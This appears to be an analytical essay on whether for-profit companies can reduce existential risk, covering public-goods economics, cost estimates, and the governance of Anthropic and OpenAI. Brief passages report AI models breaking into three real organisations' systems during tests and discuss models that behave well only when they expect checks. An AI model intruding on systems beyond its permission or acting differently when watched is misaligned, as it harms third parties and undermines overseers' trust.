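# Can for-profit companies reduce existential risk?

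## Why reducing existential risk is hard to sell

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers mostly discuss the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years, which are about 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 0.1 per cent from nuclear war. Nobody can test these estimates against past cases, because no existential catastrophe has ever happened, and informed people disagree widely about them.

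Lower existential risk benefits everyone, whether or not they pay for it, so companies that reduce it have difficulty selling their work. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s. Governments, universities and charities do much of the work of reducing these risks, but companies do some too. AI developers study how to control the models they sell. Start-ups offer tools for inspecting those models, testers and auditors charge to examine them, and insurers have begun to cover the models' failures. Outside AI, one company sold a smallpox drug to the American government, and another traded in uranium from dismantled Russian warheads.

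### A benefit that nobody can withhold

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the seller can keep people who don't pay from using it. A loaf of bread is both. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give academic journals as an example of a good that is excludable but not rival, and ocean fish as an example of the reverse. A public good, such as a stable climate or a low risk of extinction, is neither rival nor excludable. A company that makes an engineered pandemic less likely cannot limit that protection to the people who paid for it.

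People can benefit from lower existential risk while leaving others to pay for it, which economists call free riding. The prices of the products a company does sell also leave out most of their externalities, the good or harm they do to people outside the transaction. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone deciding whether to release the largest AI model yet, who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it will be the one that threatens humanity. This person cares a great deal about humanity's future, but not ten times as much as about their career, which cancelling the project would wreck. They don't want extinction, but they release the model because nearly all of the expected loss falls on other people.

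Paul Samuelson, an American economist, worked out in 1954 how much of a public good a society should buy. With bread, each person buys until one more loaf is worth to them just what it costs. With a public good everybody consumes the same unit at once, so the benefits add up. Society should go on providing more until

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where each MB is the marginal benefit to one person, meaning what one more unit is worth to them, and MC is the cost of producing that unit.

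Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. American regulators value a life at around $10 million when they weigh the cost of a safety rule. They derive the figure from what people accept in exchange for small risks, such as the extra pay in dangerous jobs. At that rate, the measure is worth $10 to each American and $3.4 billion to all 340 million together. By Samuelson's condition, the country should buy it and keep buying risk reductions of the same size until the next one costs $3.4 billion. Counting foreigners or later generations would raise that limit.

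If a company tried to sell the measure to the public, each customer would have little reason to pay, because whether they got the $10 worth of safety would hardly depend on their own payment. If a tenth of Americans still paid $5 each, half of what the measure was worth to them, the company would raise $170 million, about a sixth of its costs. Selling to one rich buyer would not solve the problem. A company worth $1 trillion that acted only to protect itself would pay about $1 million, because the measure would save it only a millionth of its value, and limited liability means its owners can't lose more than their shares.

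The American government is a more promising customer. It can tax people who would otherwise free ride, and its own citizens gain $3.4 billion from a $1 billion measure, so the measure is worth funding even if no other country contributes. Blomquist and colleagues call the United States a "privileged group", the economist Mancur Olson's term for a group with enough at stake to provide a public good alone.

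### How much would be worth paying

The worked example assumes a price for safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to estimate the right total for AI. He begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent. He then uses the value of a life to calculate that removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that is roughly 5 per cent of GDP a year, before accounting for how effective the spending is. He concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justifiable in most of the scenarios he considers, even with no weight on future generations. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion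 a year.

How well the money works turns out to matter enormously. In the March 2025 working paper that preceded the chapter, Jones expresses the best share of income to spend, s, as

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption (about 180 for an average American), and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With a risk of 1 per cent and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent. But η is a guess. In his fuller model, Jones assumes that spending could at most halve a 1 per cent risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would cut it to 0.75 per cent. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. When he runs the model ten million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, the average is 8.1 per cent. In a third of the runs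 the best amount is zero, because the risk is very small or spending barely reduces it.

The 15.8 per cent is hard to reconcile with the paper's own inputs. Ten years of spending at that rate would cost about $134,000 per American and, in the model, lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per American. The model appears to count ten years of forgone consumption as one, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. Correcting this would reduce the baseline recommendation to zero. There would still be a case for heavy spending if the risk were 5 per cent, the lower of the two median answers that Jones quotes from a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. The willingness to pay is therefore large on any reading, but the amount worth spending depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk, and there is little evidence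 on that.

Shulman and Thornley avoid part of this trouble by pricing a list of actual measures. Theirs includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that searches waste water for new pathogens, arms-control work and research on AI safety, and they expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points or more. (Humanity might recover from such a catastrophe, so this is a wider category than existential risk.) The rest is ordinary government accounting:

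- A cut of 0.1 points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, the lowest of the Department of Transportation's figures, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, because the benefit may come late, the sum is $646 billion.

About four-fifths of that goes to Americans who are already alive. The weak point is again the estimate of effectiveness. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They think that among a thousand worlds like ours, the measures would avert a catastrophe this decade in at least one. They call that a low bar, and their own best guess is five times higher. But if the true figure were below about 0.06 points, the package would fail their cautious version of the test.

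Governments do not spend like this. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, replies to Jones by looking at asteroids, which also threaten everyone. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find at least 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across, but gave the project little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier's generous estimate of the cost is $3 billion, and she guesses that the programme halved the risk. On those figures, the government acted as if an American life were worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the value she takes from Jones. Voters were not the obstacle, since only 9 per cent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence. She suspects that people find tiny probabilities hard to judge and that countries free ride on one another. Europe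 spends about half as much per head as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing.

Chevalier expects AI to be harder, because holding back costs a country income and encourages others to race ahead. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI down dramatically, and that nobody is doing so because the technology is worth too much. That overlooks testing, security and research on control, which people already buy in modest amounts, but he is right that the most expensive part of safety may be forgone revenue. Gilson reports that Jones describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's best move leaves all of them worse off. Each lab reasons that the race will go on without it, and that it may be safer than its rivals.

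### What innovators keep

Companies seldom collect most of the value they create, even when they can charge for it. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus, who studied American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. To see who gained from new technology, he looked at how far lower costs had led to higher profits rather than lower prices. He estimates that innovators captured about 7 per cent of the benefit in the first year, and that this share then shrank by 20 per cent a year as imitators caught up, patents expired and better products appeared. Over the whole life of an innovation, that leaves innovators with about 2.2 per cent of its value to society.

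At that rate, the measure in the worked example would earn $75 million and cost $1 billion. An average innovator has to create about $45 billion of value to recover $1 billion. Many inventions do, so capturing a small share doesn't rule out private research in general. Nordhaus inferred the average share from the economy as a whole, and individual shares vary widely. Drug makers with strong patents may keep a large fraction of what their products are worth, while a better method of weather forecasting, which is more like a reduction in extinction risk, soon becomes free for everyone to use.

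### What a company can charge for

Unlike the measure in the worked example, much real safety work does more than lower the risk of extinction. A bank that gives its customers access to an AI model will pay to stop the model from revealing their account details. If the same technique later helps to control far more capable systems, everyone else benefits for free. Suppose the $1 billion measure also made a product more reliable, and customers valued the reliability at $1.1 billion. A company would then carry out the measure for profit, and doing so would also cut the risk of extinction by one in a million.

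But the bank pays only to reduce its own share of the risk. It has no reason to fund work on dangers that are ten years away or fall mainly on other people, and a seller that depends on the bank will tend to work on whatever the bank wants next. Reliability also makes AI more useful, which speeds its spread. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures may also make AI systems more capable. A product can therefore sell well as a safety product and leave the overall risk about the same.

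A company's owners may want more than money. The traditional view, associated with Milton Friedman, is that a company should earn what it can and let shareholders give to good causes themselves. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in a 2017 article, *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, that this works only if shareholders can repair a harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. They give the example of a shop that could help prevent shootings more cheaply by not selling high-capacity gun magazines than by selling them and spending the profit on prevention. Extinction is the extreme case because no donation could repair it afterwards.

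Voting can limit free riding because the result binds every shareholder. If a company's shareholders voted to pay for the $1 billion measure, someone who owned a millionth of the shares would lose $1,000, and Americans together would gain $3.4 billion. This shareholder should vote yes even if they value a stranger's dollar only about a three-millionth as much as their own. A founder with a tenth of the shares would lose $100 million, and would need to value a stranger's dollar at 3 cents to vote yes. Voting also has a weakness that Hart and Zingales call amoral drift. A buyer who cares only about profit can offer a premium for the shares, and each well-meaning owner may sell because one refusal would not stop the takeover.

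### Trust, and the choice of legal form

Even willing buyers have trouble knowing what they have bought, because nobody can observe whether the chance of extinction fell by one in a million last year. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained why charities do well in markets where buyers can't check what they receive. A donor who pays to feed strangers abroad never sees the meals, so a profit-seeking supplier could deliver half the food and keep the difference. The donor therefore prefers a supplier that the law forbids to distribute profits to the people who control it. This rule removes one strong motive for cheating, but it does not make managers competent or frugal. It also limits growth, because an organisation that cannot pay out profits cannot sell shares and must rely on gifts, loans and its own surplus.

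Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires directors of an ordinary company to pursue long-term value for shareholders. Judges rarely second-guess how they do this, so directors can spend a good deal on safety if they can present it as good for the business.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter must name one or more public benefits. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit, but does not specify how much weight each should have. The company must report to its shareholders on its progress at least every two years. Only shareholders, who must generally hold at least 2 per cent of the shares, can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so the public has no way to enforce it in court.

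A charity has no shareholders. It may charge for its services, run a surplus and pay reasonable salaries, but it may not distribute profits to insiders. If it closes, its assets must go to another charitable or public purpose. American donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. A charity may also own shares in a company, so a project can combine the two forms.

### Where the money can come from

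The simplest source of income is selling products that customers want for their own use. Either the product itself makes the world safer, or the company spends part of the proceeds on work that does. Owners can also donate profits or shares to pay for research that no customer would order. Testers earn fees from AI developers who want an outside opinion of a model. Insurers collect premiums and have a reason to prevent the losses they would otherwise cover, at least up to the size an insurer can survive.

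The remaining sources of income depend on the state. A law can require companies to buy a service such as an audit, or offer them a legal advantage for doing so. A government can also buy the work itself under contract, sometimes promising years ahead to pay for a product that does not yet exist. Taxes and legal duties deal with free riding directly, since nobody can opt out, but they bring in the politics that Chevalier found in asteroid defence. Investors' capital is not another source of income, because venture funds expect a large return and somebody else must eventually pay for it.

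The same five questions apply to every case below:

1. Who pays?
2. What are they buying?
3. Is that the same thing as lower existential risk? For AI this often depends on whether lessons from today's models carry over to more capable ones.
4. What happens when profit and risk reduction part?
5. How does charity or government do the same job, and would the work have happened without the company?

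## Anthropic pays for safety research by selling frontier AI

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops and sells an AI model called Claude. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded it in 2021 because they wanted a developer that put more weight on safety. It is a frontier developer, meaning that its models are at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. It is a PBC, and the public benefit in its charter is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

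The case for selling AI to make it safe is that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study it. Training one costs billions of dollars, which few donors could pay every year but customers and investors can. By this argument, the researchers' employer has to be a business.

Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports that Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 and $580 million in April 2022, when it had about 40 staff and had not yet released Claude. In 2025 it spent $7.3 billion on computing, about ten times those two rounds combined, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. It spent almost $9 billion more in the first half of 2026.

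The argument is weaker as a case for building frontier models than for studying them. An outside researcher with good access can study a model that somebody else paid to train, and Anthropic has promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer almost as employees do. But a developer's own researchers can also change how the next model learns, and their employer can hold a model back if they are worried about it. The case for owning a frontier model therefore rests mostly on being able to decide how models are trained and released, since outsiders have little say in either.

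Dario Amodei, the chief executive, argues that the business also encourages safety. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises an interview in which he said that companies want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs the same qualities to avoid disaster. For everyday faults he is probably right, since a bank and the general public both want a model that follows instructions. But the bank judges a model by how it behaves at work, so it would also be satisfied with one that behaved well only because it expected checks. Customers have little reason to pay for research into telling such a model from one that would behave well unchecked, so Anthropic's managers have to choose to fund it.

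### What customers and investors have paid

Anthropic's own accounts put its revenue at $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* took these figures from the document that Anthropic published before its stock-market listing. The operating loss shrank from $8.06 billion in 2025 to $693 million in the first half of 2026, and the second quarter brought a profit. (Many headlines gave a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of that is an accounting charge on notes that investors could convert into shares, which became more valuable as the company did.)

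Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic has also quoted a run rate, which scales up revenue from a short recent period to a whole year. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* reported a run rate above $47 billion. Revenue over the twelve months to the end of September was only about $35 billion, so run rates and reported revenue are not comparable.

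Most customers pay by usage, mainly for work such as coding, research and analysis. More than 11,900 of them spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue. Because customers are buying labour, any reduction in existential risk comes from how Anthropic chooses to use the proceeds.

It is hard to establish how much of the money goes to safety. Mowshowitz finds a headcount of about 5,300 in the prospectus, but neither that number nor the headline costs are broken down to show safety research separately. Total operating costs in the first half of 2026 were about $17 billion. If 5 per cent of that went to safety research, it would be $850 million in six months, more than Anthropic raised in its first two years. If the share were half a per cent, it would be $85 million, which a few rich donors could match without building a frontier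 model. The theory depends heavily on which share is closer to the truth. If Anthropic published a figure, it would also need to define what counts as safety research, since blocking misuse and guarding against theft are partly ordinary costs of running the product.

Investors have now bought Anthropic's shares on a far larger scale. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that they closed that day at $97.17, which values the company at about $1.75 trillion on the widest count of its shares. The sale closed on 20 November with 1.127 billion shares sold for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Roughly $2 billion of that went to the co-founders, who sold some of their own shares.

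A private sale of shares brought in another $26 billion. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) lists Google, Microsoft and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD among the buyers. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also earn money when Anthropic buys or rents more computing power, so they gain from its growth both as shareholders and as suppliers.

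### The trust and the founders' share

Anthropic has guarded against the kind of takeover that Hart and Zingales warned of by dividing its shares into classes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus, describes them:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mostly business partners | Yes | None on most matters |
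| F | The seven co-founders, through a single share | No | 50.1 per cent of the total on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

The trust's members own no part of Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, who led America's central bank through the 2008 financial crisis, had joined the trust. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists the other members as of October: Stubbs; Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. A fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks designed for good governance rather than AI safety.

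The trustees elect and can remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board (at least four on a board of seven). The board appoints the chief executive. On paper, then, four or five people with no money at stake could replace most of the board, and the new board could replace Amodei.

The founders' single share elects the remaining directors and settles general shareholder votes. All the other voters together have 49.9 per cent, so they cannot outvote the founders. Public investors cannot override the trust either, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to override it if the employees side with them. He notes that an employee's special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that person has pledged to charity. The trust can therefore restrain Amodei only if his colleagues are not united behind him.

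This arrangement can end if the company that holds the founders' share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, that would start a 450-day transition, after which the founders and employees would lose their special votes. Shareholders still could not replace the board quickly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

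Anthropic has thus made it very hard for outsiders to take control of the company. Whether it behaves cautiously depends on the judgement of its founders, who have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth but whose reputations and life's work are still tied to the company.

### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic tells investors that its directors have to balance its mission and profit, not that the mission will always come first. In its prospectus, it uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and states that it cannot assure anyone it will achieve that purpose. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought this gave Anthropic wide leeway to decide for itself whether it was benefiting society.

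The Greek site newmoney reports, in *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, that Anthropic's founders urge future shareholders not to treat buying shares as a simple investment. It also reports that Anthropic lists drifting from its mission as a business risk, because drift could damage the culture that attracts talented staff. If that is right, researchers who would resign over recklessness give the company a financial reason to be careful. That incentive would weaken if AI systems took over more of those researchers' work.

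Nearly a third of the filing deals with risks, including the risk that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later claim they were misled, so the length of the list is poor evidence of caution. Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction himself, thought Anthropic was trying to sound like a normal company by playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

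### Research that rivals can use

Some of what Anthropic produces is a public good: OpenAI and Google can use its published safety results for free.

One example is a July 2026 study of verbalizable representations, which are, roughly, patterns inside a model that the model can put into words. Such work bears on whether people can find out what a model is representing without relying on its self-reports. Another example is an August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that look for ways to make models behave as intended. That study covered ten target failures and involved 28 human researchers.

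Publishing the methods lets other developers, universities and charities try them on their own models. Anthropic isn't paid when they do, though publishing may improve its reputation and help it recruit. A university could have studied the inner workings of a smaller model whose weights anyone can download. Automated research fits the theory better, because it depends on AI systems good enough to do a researcher's job, and the companies that train such systems have them first.

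Both lines of work could also speed up AI development. A developer that understands its model's internal patterns may find ways to improve the model, and a system that can run safety experiments can probably run other experiments too. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic also concedes in the prospectus that models produced this way might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

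### When caution costs money

Anthropic has given up some sales. In April 2026 it restricted its model Mythos Preview to selected organisations, for use in cybersecurity, because it considered the model's abilities too dangerous for general release. It also opposed the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the American government then moved to restrict its public contracts. One court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour in August, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. This dispute is the clearest case of Anthropic losing money over a principle, although the principle concerns the abuse of state power more than the loss of control of AI.

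Anthropic's record on its own safety rules is less encouraging. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for training and releasing more dangerous models, and included a pledge to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

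A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped alone while a less careful rival was close behind, the rival would soon have the most capable model and the world might be no safer. But a company with a large lead loses little by pausing. The old pledge mattered because it also applied when rivals were close and Anthropic had much to lose by pausing, and the new policy makes an exception for that case.

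Anthropic stopped some work in the summer of 2026. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Pausing these environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model learns from rewards, delays progress that customers would pay for. However, the pause came after the harm, and any company whose product had broken into other people's computers would have legal and commercial reasons to do something similar.

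Amodei went further in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside the leading developers, for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first. Ten days later it launched a new model, Opus 5.5, and Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* pointed out the contrast.

The launch does not show that Amodei was insincere. In Jones's prisoner's dilemma, a developer can honestly prefer that everyone slow down and still do best by racing until the others agree to slow down too. That also makes the essay weak evidence of restraint, because Anthropic gave up little by publishing it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

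### Whether a cautious company should compete

Critics of Anthropic's strategy make two separate claims. The first is that the companies that survive will have learned to act like profit maximisers, whatever their founders once believed. Staying at the frontier costs tens of billions of dollars, investors supply that only to companies they expect to grow, and a company that stops to be careful falls behind and loses its funding. The change to the scaling policy is what we would expect if this claim is true.

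Anthropic's finances only partly fit the argument. Its shareholders bought their shares knowing they could not dismiss the founders. The company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and the November sales added nearly $118 billion before fees. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Spread over ten years, that would be $80 billion a year, so if Anthropic halted all sales for six months, it would owe something like $40 billion for computing, plus salaries. It could afford that, but it would lose its market position, since customers who pay by use can leave quickly. Anthropic now faces more pressure from competitors than from investors, and no share structure can protect it from competitors.

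The other claim is that Anthropic speeds up the AI race. Each strong model gives rivals a reason to hurry, and Anthropic's orders for computing power help finance more data centres and chips. David Hsu of the Wharton business school objected, in comments to CBS News, that Anthropic wants investors to pay for such a race even though it admits safety may not keep up.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the race would go on without it, and that a careful company near the front can set standards that others copy. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's first scaling policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework five months after that. When Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match it. A frontier company also knows things that governments need to know, and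 officials may take its warnings more seriously when acting on them would hurt its own sales. But if rivals tightened their rules because Anthropic had, they may also feel free to loosen them now that it has dropped its pledge to pause.

A rough formula separates the points in dispute. Anthropic's presence lowers existential risk if

p × (R − r) + n > d

Here p is the chance that Anthropic, rather than a rival, builds the first system capable of causing a catastrophe. R is the risk if a rival builds it, and r is the risk if Anthropic does. Anthropic's published research, example and advice to governments lower the risk by n, and a faster race raises it by d. Suppose p is 25 per cent, R is 10 per cent and r is 8 per cent. Being the safer builder then lowers the risk by only half a percentage point. If a faster race added a full point, Anthropic's research and influence would have to lower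 the risk by more than half a point for the company to reduce risk overall. These numbers are invented, but for most plausible values, Anthropic's effect on other developers matters more than how carefully it builds its own models.

Researchers could investigate some of this. To help measure d, they could check whether rivals release models sooner or spend more after Anthropic launches a model. They could also check whether rivals use its published safety methods, or adopt a safeguard that reduces their sales and keep it when Anthropic relaxes its own. Independent tests and incident records would help to estimate the gap between R and r, and the three break-ins suggest the gap is smaller than Anthropic's supporters hope. A published safety budget would also help.

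The strongest evidence would be Anthropic declining to sell a finished, profitable model while a competitor sold a similar one. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. The restricted release of Mythos Preview was a partial example. Now that Anthropic is listed, it must publish its revenue every quarter, so outsiders will be able to estimate the cost of the next such decision.

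## OpenAI's capped returns and the charity that holds its shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. Donations were far too small to pay for the computing it wanted, so in March 2019 it created a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI capped its investors' returns. It promised anything above the cap to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company.

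### How the cap worked

OpenAI (2019) capped returns for its first investors at 100 times their investment and expected lower multiples in later rounds. Each investor negotiated a cap separately. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was not part of the first round (Fortune, 2019), so the 100-times figure never applied to it. By 2021 the chief executive, Sam Altman, was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post.

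TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million first-round investment, whose return would be capped at $1 billion. If the stake produced $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it produced $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

Only a minority of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their entire investment.

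The cap was supposed to weaken the temptation to put profit before safety, but investors still gain from further growth until they reach it. The legal scholar Gad Weiss (2026) adds two objections in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. Large technology companies often invest for reasons that a cap doesn't affect, such as early access to the technology or a new customer for their data centres. And investors whose returns are capped may oppose giving up money now for a larger gain later, which safety often requires.

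Suppose the $10 million stake will be worth $1 billion if OpenAI releases a model now. If the company spends a year making the model safer, the stake has an even chance of being worth $3 billion or $200 million. Without a cap, waiting is worth $1.6 billion on average, so the investor should favour it. The cap limits the stake to $1 billion, which lowers the average value of waiting to $600 million, so the investor should push for release. A cap would also make a reckless gamble with a huge payoff less attractive, so it can make investors either more or less careful, depending on which choice looks financially risky.

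### Why control weakens as the bills grow

Weiss uses the term "aligned structuring" for arrangements that limit what an AI start-up's owners can earn, or that give power over the company to outsiders with no money at stake. He applies it to both OpenAI's design and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. His main objection is that formal power, such as the right to appoint directors, is only part of control. Whoever supplies capital, computing power or expertise can threaten to withhold it. Even directors who care only about the public may then give way, because they think the public would lose more if the company failed.

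OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Microsoft promptly offered jobs to him and to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and many of the staff would probably have followed them. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. The nonprofit kept its legal rights throughout, including the power to dismiss the chief executive, but its board had no way to keep the researchers or replace Microsoft's computing power.

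The problem grows with the size of the next funding round. A start-up that needs $10 million can turn down an investor who dislikes its rules and find another. The few investors who can supply $10 billion can take it to a rival that offers ordinary shares. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) predicts that such competition will make nonprofit labs more like their commercial rivals. OpenAI's removal of the caps fits that prediction. The Information reported that replacing profit-sharing units with ordinary stock would satisfy a commitment to investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank, and that uncapped returns would make a stock-market listing possible again.

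McDonnell and Rozenshtein are more hopeful than Weiss about nonprofit control itself. They point to foundation-owned companies, which are common in Denmark. Most studies find that these companies do about as well financially as comparable ones, often with less risk and more stability. There is less evidence on their social record, but it suggests a similar pattern. But well-known examples such as Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk are established, profitable businesses that can pay for much of their growth themselves, so their foundations rarely have to bargain with outside investors over the company's survival.

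Weiss doubts that governments should require aligned structuring or rely on it. Directors of ordinary companies already have wide freedom to spend on safety, and unusual structures may deter the investors and skilled staff that a careful developer needs. He thinks a structure could work where the outsiders have real leverage, and he wants regulators to examine how power is divided in practice at each company. One useful test would be whether the company could survive a year without new investment. By that test, OpenAI's nonprofit is in a weak position as long as the company has to keep raising tens of billions of dollars.

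### What the attorneys general required

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. In April 2025 a group that included three Nobel laureates urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, to stop the plan. A coalition of nonprofits and labour leaders had petitioned California's attorney general a week earlier. In May OpenAI dropped its plan to remove the nonprofit from control, but it still told California, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the petitioners had serious misconceptions about OpenAI's charitable focus.

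The two states accepted a revised plan in October 2025. The company became a PBC called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out the conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
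- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests, unlike the directors of an ordinary PBC.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the PBC's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.

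On paper, the committee's power to stop a release is stronger than any power Anthropic has given its trust. Delaware's attorney general also backs it, whereas no public official backs an ordinary PBC's duty to the public. The attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to serve, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

The weakest point is the overlap between the two boards. When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. A second director had to leave the PBC's board within a year. Most of the people who would have to overrule the company would therefore be overruling a board they sit on. The Foundation also keeps its control only while it holds a special class of shares, Class N, which its board may give up. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general 21 days before agreeing to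 a change of control, but the memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto.

Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal was an attempt to do so, but its quick reversal supports Weissman's conclusion. OpenAI's pauses in training during 2026 suggest that the company sometimes puts caution ahead of revenue, though it is unclear whether the committee had to insist on them.

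### What the charity received

The Foundation got 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation also got a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The further the price is above that level, the more shares it gets.

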